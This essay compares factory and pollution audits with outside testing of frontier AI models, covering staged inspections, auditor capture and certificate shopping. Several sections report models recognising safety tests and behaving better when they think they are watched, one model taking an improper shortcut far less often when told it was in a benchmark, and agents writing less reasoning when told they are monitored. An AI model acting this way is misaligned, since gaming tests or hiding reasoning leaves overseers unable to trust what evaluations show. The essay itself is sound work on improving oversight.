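A heavier penalty would not change this, because a factory that stages successfully never pays it. Better auditors would help, but if they detect the staging with probability *q*, the factory's expected cost is 5 + 0.3 × *q* × 400, which exceeds 100 only when *q* is above about 0.79.

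Semi-announced audits do not help much either. A factory that knows the auditors will come within a certain four weeks could actually follow the rules for that period and then go back to normal. If following the rules costs 100 a year, doing so for four weeks costs about 8.

Unannounced visits also have to be fairly frequent. With a penalty of 400, breaking the rules is cheaper than following them if the chance of a visit is below 0.25. The example also overstates the benefit of unannounced visits, because it assumes that a factory without notice can stage nothing. A factory can keep false books and a secret subcontractor ready all year. One worker in Myanmar described going home through the back as the auditor came in at the front, which takes only a few minutes' warning. Surprise works best against abuses that are expensive or awkward to conceal all the time, such as locked exits or missing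 safety equipment.

Transparentem recommends that auditors arrive unannounced at night or at weekends, when they are more likely to find forced overtime and child labour. It also advises buyers to tell suppliers beforehand that such visits are part of the arrangement, because a manager may otherwise turn the auditors away.

### When the AI company prepares

Evaluators normally need the company's permission to test an unreleased model, so the company knows when they will test it and chooses the version they get. That version can differ from the one the public receives.

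Something similar happened in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta advertised a high score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The version in second place was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. When LMArena ranked the version that anyone could download, it came about 30 places lower. Meta's announcement did mention an "experimental chat version", but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. Meta had also privately tested many variants on the site, which is closer to certificate shopping.

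Maverick's experimental version was a kind of show factory. The leaderboard measured popularity, so the harm was limited to some misled customers. But a company could do the same in a safety test by sending evaluators a more cautious model than the one it sells.

A more ordinary case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has prepared for an inspection or fixed a fault. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report a week later. OpenAI released the model on November 17. An early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biological screening, while versions with the full safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported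 the early version's results, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI was staging anything, and a company should fix what its evaluators find. But a company that only wanted to pass could train its model to refuse requests like those in the benchmark, and the evaluator's second run would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, evaluators need questions the company has not seen.

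Evaluators can also question the company directly. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI answered what METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Such answers, like a factory's payroll records, are only reliable if the company is honest. Still, a false written answer could embarrass the company later in a way that silence would not.

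A surprise test would prevent most of this. If evaluators use the same model as paying customers, on a day the company does not know about, the company has no opportunity to give them a special version.

### When the model recognises the test

A model can recognize a test without the company's help. It may infer from an implausible story, for instance, that the task was built as a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this evaluation awareness to psychology experiments in which people behave differently because they know researchers are studying them. Such awareness could undermine safety testing, because a model might hide a dangerous ability or behave well only when it detects a test.

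Evaluators had run into the problem by 2025. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of the tests. Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Igor Ivanov’s Shortform* quotes this from Anthropic's system card, the technical report that a company publishes with a model.

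The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo found that a checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 43% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%, according to the trade publication Forkast. Forkast reports 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at length. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness, according to highlights from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

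The dip at GPT-5.6 Sol may mean that the model recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised as many but wrote about them less. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, argues that models are increasingly aware of being tested without saying so. It suggests that Anthropic may have contributed to this by accidentally training two of its models on the contents of their reasoning, which could have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

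Anthropic has therefore looked for awareness in its models' internal activity as well as in what they write. In 43% of the Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts from one automated audit, Anthropic's investigators connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from the system card and complains that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a test result is still valid if the model noticed the test but acted as it would have anyway.

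The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own findings on December 2, 2026. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon correctly wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. The 96% should not be compared with Anthropic's 43%, because it comes from a single test and considering the question is a much weaker sign than acting on the answer.

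In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

### Does awareness change what models do?

Telling a model that it is being tested sometimes clearly changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line said the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the effect on Fable 5.2 is large.

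In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large one. Correct and incorrect purposes shifted the results in opposite directions.

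The two findings are more compatible than they first appear. The line that peralice added revealed not only that the model was being tested but also part of the test's purpose, because it said that the benchmark measured behaviour. A model may look safer than it is if it guesses the purpose correctly, or less safe if it guesses wrongly. Staging in a factory always makes the factory look better, so a sceptical reader knows which way to correct a suspiciously good audit, but may not know which way to correct a model's results.

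UK AISI faced this difficulty when it tested whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research. Neither did so spontaneously, but UK AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It wrote that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

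Unannounced audits do not keep a model from recognizing a test. A factory manager needs advance notice because it takes time to coach workers and send children home, but a model needs no time to prepare and normally gets no warning of a test anyway. The test's content gives it away, and that content is the same whether or not the company knew that evaluators were coming. An unannounced factory auditor also sees real work, whereas an AI evaluator has usually invented the tasks.

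### Substitutes for an unannounced visit

The closest match to an unannounced inspection is to buy access anonymously. Evaluators could open an ordinary paid account, test the model that customers get, and repeat the test every few weeks to see whether the company had changed it. If anyone can download a model, evaluators don't need to hide who they are, which is why LMArena could rank the public version of Maverick for itself.

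Anonymous testing has limits. A company that watches for misuse may well close an account that keeps asking about pathogens, with good reason. The evaluators would also see only released models with their safeguards on, so they would never have encountered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Anonymity also wouldn't make a contrived task any harder for a model to recognise.

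Records of ordinary use are a more promising way to deal with evaluation awareness. If evaluators read records of a model's real work, there was no test for the model to recognise. They can also build tests from these records, so that the tasks resemble real work. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra, simulating its staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent, to forecast how the model might misbehave. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison also depended on records of real use, and OpenAI is now starting to track the gap they found.

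But the company holds these records of ordinary use, as a factory holds its time cards. Outside evaluators should choose their own sample, though privacy will limit what they can read. Ordinary use also includes few of the situations that matter most. A model may go for months without a real opportunity to tamper with its successor's training, so its good record would be weak evidence of what it would do with one. Evaluators will still need to test for rare dangers with invented scenarios.

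If auditors are always present, there is no audit day to prepare for. A company can stage compliance for a visit, but doing so for a team that comes in every morning would be far more expensive, and in the factory example the cost would approach that of complying. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots at OpenAI are too short to have this effect, and are more like a long announced audit than a permanent inspectorate.

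Constant monitoring could also change how models behave, though not necessarily for the better. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less of their reasoning when told they are being monitored, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. If monitoring never stops, evaluators at least see the same behaviour that occurs in use. That helps only as long as the monitor covers everything the model does and can interpret it.

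Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internal workings. They could then look for signs that the model is aware of being tested but does not mention it, and alter its internal activity during a test to see whether its behaviour changes, as evaluators did with Mythos Preview. This would be like a factory auditor watching what happens once the workers believe the auditor has left. But only the company can grant this access to a model it keeps private, so evaluators who want it have to give up their anonymity.

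## Who pays and chooses the auditor

An auditor may see a locked exit and leave it out of the report, or may not look very hard because a bad finding would annoy the client. Both can result from auditor capture, in which an auditor's judgement shifts in favour of the audited party because the auditor depends on that party. Often the auditor needs the fee or the next contract, but the need for access, friendships and the hope of a job can have the same effect. Capture doesn't require a bribe, and the auditor may not notice that their judgement has changed.

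Pressure on garment-factory auditors can be explicit. Auditors described to Human Rights Watch requests to delete findings, or to report the more serious ones orally or in separate emails, which kept them out of the audit report.

Such accounts show that clients apply pressure, but not how much it changes the reports. To measure that, researchers need independent records of what the auditors should have found, and hardly any exist for factory audits. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India.

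### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Most of the plants made textiles, but the auditors measured smoke and waste water, not the wages or fire exits that garment auditors check. Pollution has the advantage that a second person can remeasure it with the same instruments.

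Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year for about a day and reported to both the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

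Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

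- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.
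- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also arranged back-checks at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to choose one in that band, because it passes without looking unusual.

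Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80% across all the pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. This makes it hard to attribute the difference to a few dishonest firms under the old system or better auditors under the new one.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). That difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute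 this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It seldom took its harshest measures against plants slightly over the limit, but for readings more than ten times the limit it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### How much a pass was worth

Suppose 59 of 100 plants exceed the particle limit and auditors report 7 plants for exceeding it. If all 7 reports are correct, the other 52 plants over the limit are among the 93 that passed. A plant that passed then has a 52/93, or about 56%, chance of being over the limit. The chance was 59% before the audit, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a pass.

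Particles were an especially bad case. Repeating the calculation for all pollutants, using the study's average figures, gives a better result for the old system and a much better one for the new.

| System and pollutant | Readings over the limit, by back-check | Readings auditors reported as over the limit | Chance that a passed reading was over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, particles only | 59% | 7% | 56% |
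| Old system, all pollutants | 44.3% | 15.5% | 34% |
| New system, all pollutants | 38.5% | 33.1% | 8% |

The last column makes the auditors look somewhat more accurate than they were, because it assumes that every violation they reported was real. Pollution varies from day to day, so a back-check would not have confirmed all of those violations, which means that more of the passes must have been false. The back-checked plants under the old system were also not a random sample. But the gap between 34% and 8% is large enough that a good deal of error would not erase it.

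The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depends on the others to work. If a central fund pays but the plant still chooses, the plant can shop for a lenient auditor. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover the work, and without back-checks an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that step.

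Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the extra cost was $1,300 per plant and the benefits were $7,300. They warn that the results may weaken after two years, for example if back-checkers begin to collude with auditors.

### Who paid, and who had been there before

The closest equivalent to this experiment for factory social audits is *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a statistical analysis of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories, many of which made garments. One of the world's largest social auditing companies supplied the data on condition of anonymity. The audits date from 2004 to 2009, not from 2004 to 2006 as Human Rights Watch states.

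Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer paid, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before.

The make-up of the team mattered about as much. Mixed-gender teams recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, and all-female teams about 5% more. Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more, though the gain shrank with each year. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference.

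Unannounced audits recorded only 0.2 more violations on average than announced ones, a difference that could easily be chance. This is weaker support for unannounced visits than one might expect, but a factory with false books can also deceive an auditor who arrives without warning.

Auditors who return to a factory may record fewer violations because they look where they looked last time and miss new problems, or because they have become friendly with the managers. The data cannot separate these explanations, but rotating auditors would help with both, and Short and colleagues recommend it. Audit firms have a reason to resist rotation, because auditors work faster in factories they already know.

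Nobody rechecked these audits, so a lower count of violations may sometimes mean that an experienced auditor sensibly ignored something trivial. This explains the effect of payment less convincingly, because who pays for an audit does not change the conditions in the factory. Factories that paid could have had fewer violations if brands tended to make their better factories pay, but the researchers found no sign of this in their interviews.

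An 8% difference looks small beside the results from Gujarat. The two studies measured different things, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the choice of auditor probably explains part of the gap. In Gujarat, the plant that paid the auditor had also picked it and could replace it. In the factory data, the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid could not easily switch auditors. If who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, then ending developers' payments to AI evaluators will not be enough to make the evaluators independent.

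### Access instead of a fee

According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and METR did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. Anthropic's chief executive now names METR as an example of the evaluators who should verify what AI companies do.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. So it has no fee from Anthropic to lose. But Anthropic goes further and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for any evaluator to achieve. METR cannot study an unreleased model or read internal documents without the company's permission, and a company that dislikes one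 report can decline to take part in the next.

METR has described how this affected its own work. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May.

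The terms were better than before. Companies had previously had the right to review and approve some of METR's reports, but in the pilot they could not veto the industry-wide one. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response. But METR also lists several concessions:

- Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its private information in the report.
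- Companies could redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting one.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies.

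METR says that its need for strong working relationships with the companies influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions during it, but it stands by its conclusions. Its reasons are fairly good, though they rest on its own account that the omitted claims were weak or marginal and that it mentioned every important redaction.

Readers have to trust METR's judgement on both points. Careful writers drop claims that the evidence doesn't support, but if METR demanded stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, the report would favour the companies even if every sentence in it was true. Because a company could leave the pilot silently, readers also can't tell whether a fifth one joined and left when the findings looked bad.

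METR later reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed these terms in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto can still make a reviewer cautious, but METR expected different terms in future.

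By November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions, and it used this right to report that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its July models might have crossed an early warning threshold. A thoroughly captured evaluator would have kept quiet about both. Still, the disagreement had little consequence for Anthropic, because METR agreed that the risk from those models was low. A finding that would delay an important release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

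### Rules for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency. Under AEF-1, the company that provides the AI system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as evaluation staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

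In September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The signatories want every frontier company to admit evaluators on five conditions:

- The evaluators are meaningfully independent and control what they write. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and never make payment depend on the findings.
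- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited redactions, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will continue after such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

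The condition on retaliation does the most to address capture, because an evaluator who is free to publish may still be afraid to. But the signatories do not say who would provide the funding, or what would happen to a company that did not renew an evaluator's access.

### The case against the evaluators

Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are far too close to the industry to count as independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that assessed those companies. He also quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment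 materially less.

Five days later, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman looked for loopholes in AEF-1. The checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so an evaluator can answer "no" after leaving the company last month or while considering a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

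Bak-Coleman gives examples of job ties between METR's evaluations and the companies they cover. METR's November assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's May report, which covered OpenAI, credited someone who had recently left OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention this. METR did not hide the job talks, which Bak-Coleman learned about from its own disclosures, and its "no" on simultaneous employment was accurate. The problem was the checklist's question, which does not cover job talks or recent employment.

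AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though the evaluator must disclose a competitor's equity stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake. If the stake influenced Goodfire, it would presumably make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI. But OpenAI has reportedly considered buying Goodfire, and a possible sale would give Goodfire a reason to be more lenient.

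Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that it cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. These objections are harder to meet with a better checklist. Evaluators could disclose their donors' stakes, at least the large ones, but disclosing that they want to be invited back would tell readers nothing new, because every evaluator does.

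Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Some of the evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

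Gyges doubts METR's financial independence too. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from. METR has mostly cut that tie, but recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects this money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof.

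Evidence from Gujarat suggests that the last objection, that Anthropic can dismiss METR whenever it likes, is the most important, though Gyges treats it as the least. Plants there got favourable reports from auditors they could replace, while the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants that could not replace them.

### The evaluators' replies

Evaluators and AI companies reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging frontier models. Curi reports this defence, but also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended.

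Better-trained teams found more violations in the factory data, which gives the argument from expertise some support. A ban on anyone who had worked at an AI company in the past four years would exclude many of the people most likely to notice something wrong. Bak-Coleman himself mentions a compromise used by two American heart associations, which let experts with a relevant tie discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee could explain OpenAI's systems to the evaluators while others wrote the conclusions. Someone in talks about a job at the company should probably leave the team.

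A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that pointing to personal connections is guilt by association, and that critics should identify specific bad decisions instead. That is a reasonable standard for accusing individuals, and none of the critics has shown that a friendship or a donor changed a finding. But conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders usually can't observe such changes. Gujarat's false readings were discovered only because someone measured again. The commenter accepts that evaluators' fear of losing access to models is a better criticism.

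### Would central funding help?

In Gujarat, a central fund, rather than the audited plant, paid the auditor. A similar fund seems like a natural reform for AI audits, perhaps financed by a levy on AI companies. Its effect would depend on what the evaluator stands to lose.

Suppose a harsh report raises an evaluator's chance of losing a company's cooperation by *p*. Without that cooperation, the evaluator would lose future fees worth *F* and future access worth *A*, so the expected loss from writing the report is *p* × (*F* + *A*). Central funding removes *F*, which could be most of the loss for a consulting firm. For METR, *F* is already close to zero apart from the free use of models, so the expected loss remains roughly *p* × *A*.

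Central funding would still help. It could replace money from donors who hold stakes in AI companies, and pay for more staff. It would also let an evaluator survive being shut out by one company, as the open letter's signatories want. Central funding matters more if commercial firms take over the work. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies, and that the alternatives include contractors such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients. Such firms may have fewer friends at AI companies, but they would bring back the usual problem of auditors being paid by the companies they audit.

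The UK AI Security Institute needs no fees from AI companies, but it still needs their permission to access their models, so public funding alone does not free it from their influence. Reducing that influence requires limiting a company's power to choose its evaluator. Gujarat did this by assigning auditors to plants, which were legally required to submit an audit. An AI company might likewise have to accept an evaluator picked by a regulator or an independent panel. A weaker version would be a fixed-term contract that the company could not end because of a finding, with a public notice if either side left early.

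Under the White House accord, each company is to hire its own external auditor. This resembles the old system in Gujarat, where audits were mandatory but plants could choose their auditors. AI evaluators do have more to lose from a poor-quality report, because they publish under their own names and there are few of them. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but they cite American experience as evidence that those reasons are not enough without oversight.

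Assigning auditors would be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in the first year, and any of them could measure smoke. The AI field has a handful of organisations with different specialities, and each needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need to learn a client's books, and that seems right for embedded evaluators too. Individual staff could rotate more often than the organisation does, which would bring in people with a fresh view of the company while the organisation kept some of what it had learned.

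Back-checks require something that two teams can measure in the same way. A second evaluator could rerun a random part of the first one's tests, or read the same sample of records without seeing the first team's notes. But many of the most important conclusions are judgements about what a model might do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people already talk of "verifying" and "auditing" although science has no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Without such a measure, a back-checker who reached a different conclusion could not show that the first evaluator had been lenient, and nobody could base evaluators' pay on accuracy the way Gujarat did with its auditors.

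## Certificate shopping

Certificate shopping means choosing among auditors, standards or repeated tests and showing only the favourable result. For example, a factory that fails one audit can order another and show its buyers only the one it passed. Unlike capture, this can mislead buyers even if every auditor is honest and independent.

### What repeated audits do to a pass

Auditors see only a sample of workers and records, so a factory with serious violations has some chance *p* of passing an audit by luck. If it is audited *n* times and the audits are independent, it fails all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so its chance of passing at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

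With *p* = 0.2, an audit catches the bad factory four times out of five, but five attempts give the factory a 67% chance of at least one pass. If it had to show all five results, its chance of a clean record would be 0.2⁵, or 0.03%.

| Audits | Chance of at least one pass | Chance of passing every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.00001% |

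When factories can repeat an audit until they pass, buyers lose most of the information they paid for. In a hypothetical group of 100 factories, 30 are bad, and an audit passes good factories 90% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. If each factory has one audit, 63 good factories and 6 bad ones pass, so 9% of those that pass are bad. If each can try up to five times, almost all 70 good factories and about 20 bad ones pass, so 22% of those that pass are bad. A buyer who chose a factory at random, without any audits, would have a 30% chance of picking a bad one.

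Shopping is also fairly cheap. A bad factory that keeps trying until it passes needs five audits on average (1/*p*). Human Rights Watch cites prices of $645 to $3,700 per audit, so five would cost about $3,200 to $18,500, which may be much less than a large order is worth.

Real audits are not independent, though. Forged time cards that fool one auditor will probably fool the next. If all five auditors would reach the same verdict, the chance of a pass stays at 20%. But a factory also learns from each failure what auditors look for, and it can seek out lenient ones. If each auditor would pass it half the time, two attempts give it a 75% chance. The 67% therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for real factories.

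Ordering a second audit can also be legitimate. A factory that fails, unblocks its exits and then passes has done what an audit should make it do. But a buyer who sees only the last certificate can't tell this factory from one that changed nothing and passed a second audit.

### How the clothing trade makes it easy

Retailers require an audit or certificate, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*. Several schemes, including BSCI and SA8000, cover much the same ground, and each approves more than one audit firm. A factory whose buyers accept any of these schemes can therefore choose both its scheme and its audit firm.

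Suppliers compare auditors' strictness as well as their prices. The owner of an auditing firm told Human Rights Watch that suppliers typically talk to a few firms to find out whether the auditor is "strict or flexible". He said some mention a bad experience with a rigid auditor and hint at 50 or 100 future audits for a flexible one. He also complained of unscrupulous firms that quote a low fee and then, at the closing meeting, offer to fix the problems as consultants and come back for another audit.

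Brands shop for auditors too. An auditor in Indonesia failed a factory for paying less than the minimum wage and concealing working hours, and later learned that the brand had hired another firm. He estimated that clients had retaliated like this in about 20% of the cases he had worked on.

Promising 50 audits to a flexible firm is an attempt to capture the auditor as well as to shop for a certificate. Shopping would work even without the promise, because honest auditors differ in what they find. In the factory data studied by Short and colleagues, better-trained teams recorded more violations. A factory that knows which firms send inexperienced auditors can benefit from hiring one of them, even if all the auditors do their best.

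There is still little evidence on how common this is. The 20% is one anonymous man's estimate, and an auditor may easily mistake an ordinary lost client for retaliation. The estimate also doesn't cover factories that hide a failed audit from their buyers. The large audit datasets can't settle the question. Short and colleagues got theirs from a single auditing company, so a factory that moved to a competitor after a bad result would drop out of the data. Audit firms don't publish their reports, so outsiders can't look for the same factory under two firms.

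### Is it bad to have several schemes?

There is a reasonable case for having more than one scheme. Auditing for forced labour and auditing for fire safety take different skills, and a specialist may do better than a generalist with a longer checklist. Competition can also lower fees. If the only scheme were poor, a conscientious brand would have no alternative.

Certificate shopping is a problem mainly when schemes are substitutes. If two schemes both claim to cover fire exits, a factory that fails one can try the other. If buyers demand both a fire certificate and a wage certificate, a factory can't use one to make up for failing the other.

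The cost of overlapping audits is also a good argument for mutual recognition, in which buyers accept one another's audits. At the prices above, a factory with ten customers who each want their own audit could pay $6,450 to $37,000 a year, not counting the time its managers spend with auditors. The same money would pay for one much longer audit, or for some of the repairs.

But mutual recognition can make certificate shopping more rewarding. If ten buyers each order their own audit and leave when the factory fails, a bad factory with a 20% chance of passing each audit keeps about two buyers. If all ten accept any valid certificate, a single pass is enough to keep them all. Buyers who share passes should therefore also share failures, so that a factory that failed one scheme's audit can't show another scheme's certificate to a buyer who doesn't know about the failure.

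### Twenty-seven private models

The best-documented case in AI comes from LMArena, a leaderboard that scores models by visitors' votes. LMArena let companies test unreleased models under false names and see their scores, but it published a model's score only if the company released the model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted the private models on the site between January and March 2025 and attributed 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

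A score from a limited number of votes is partly luck, so the highest of several scores will be too high on average. The size of this error is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These can't both be true of the same simulation, because trying more variants should raise the gain.

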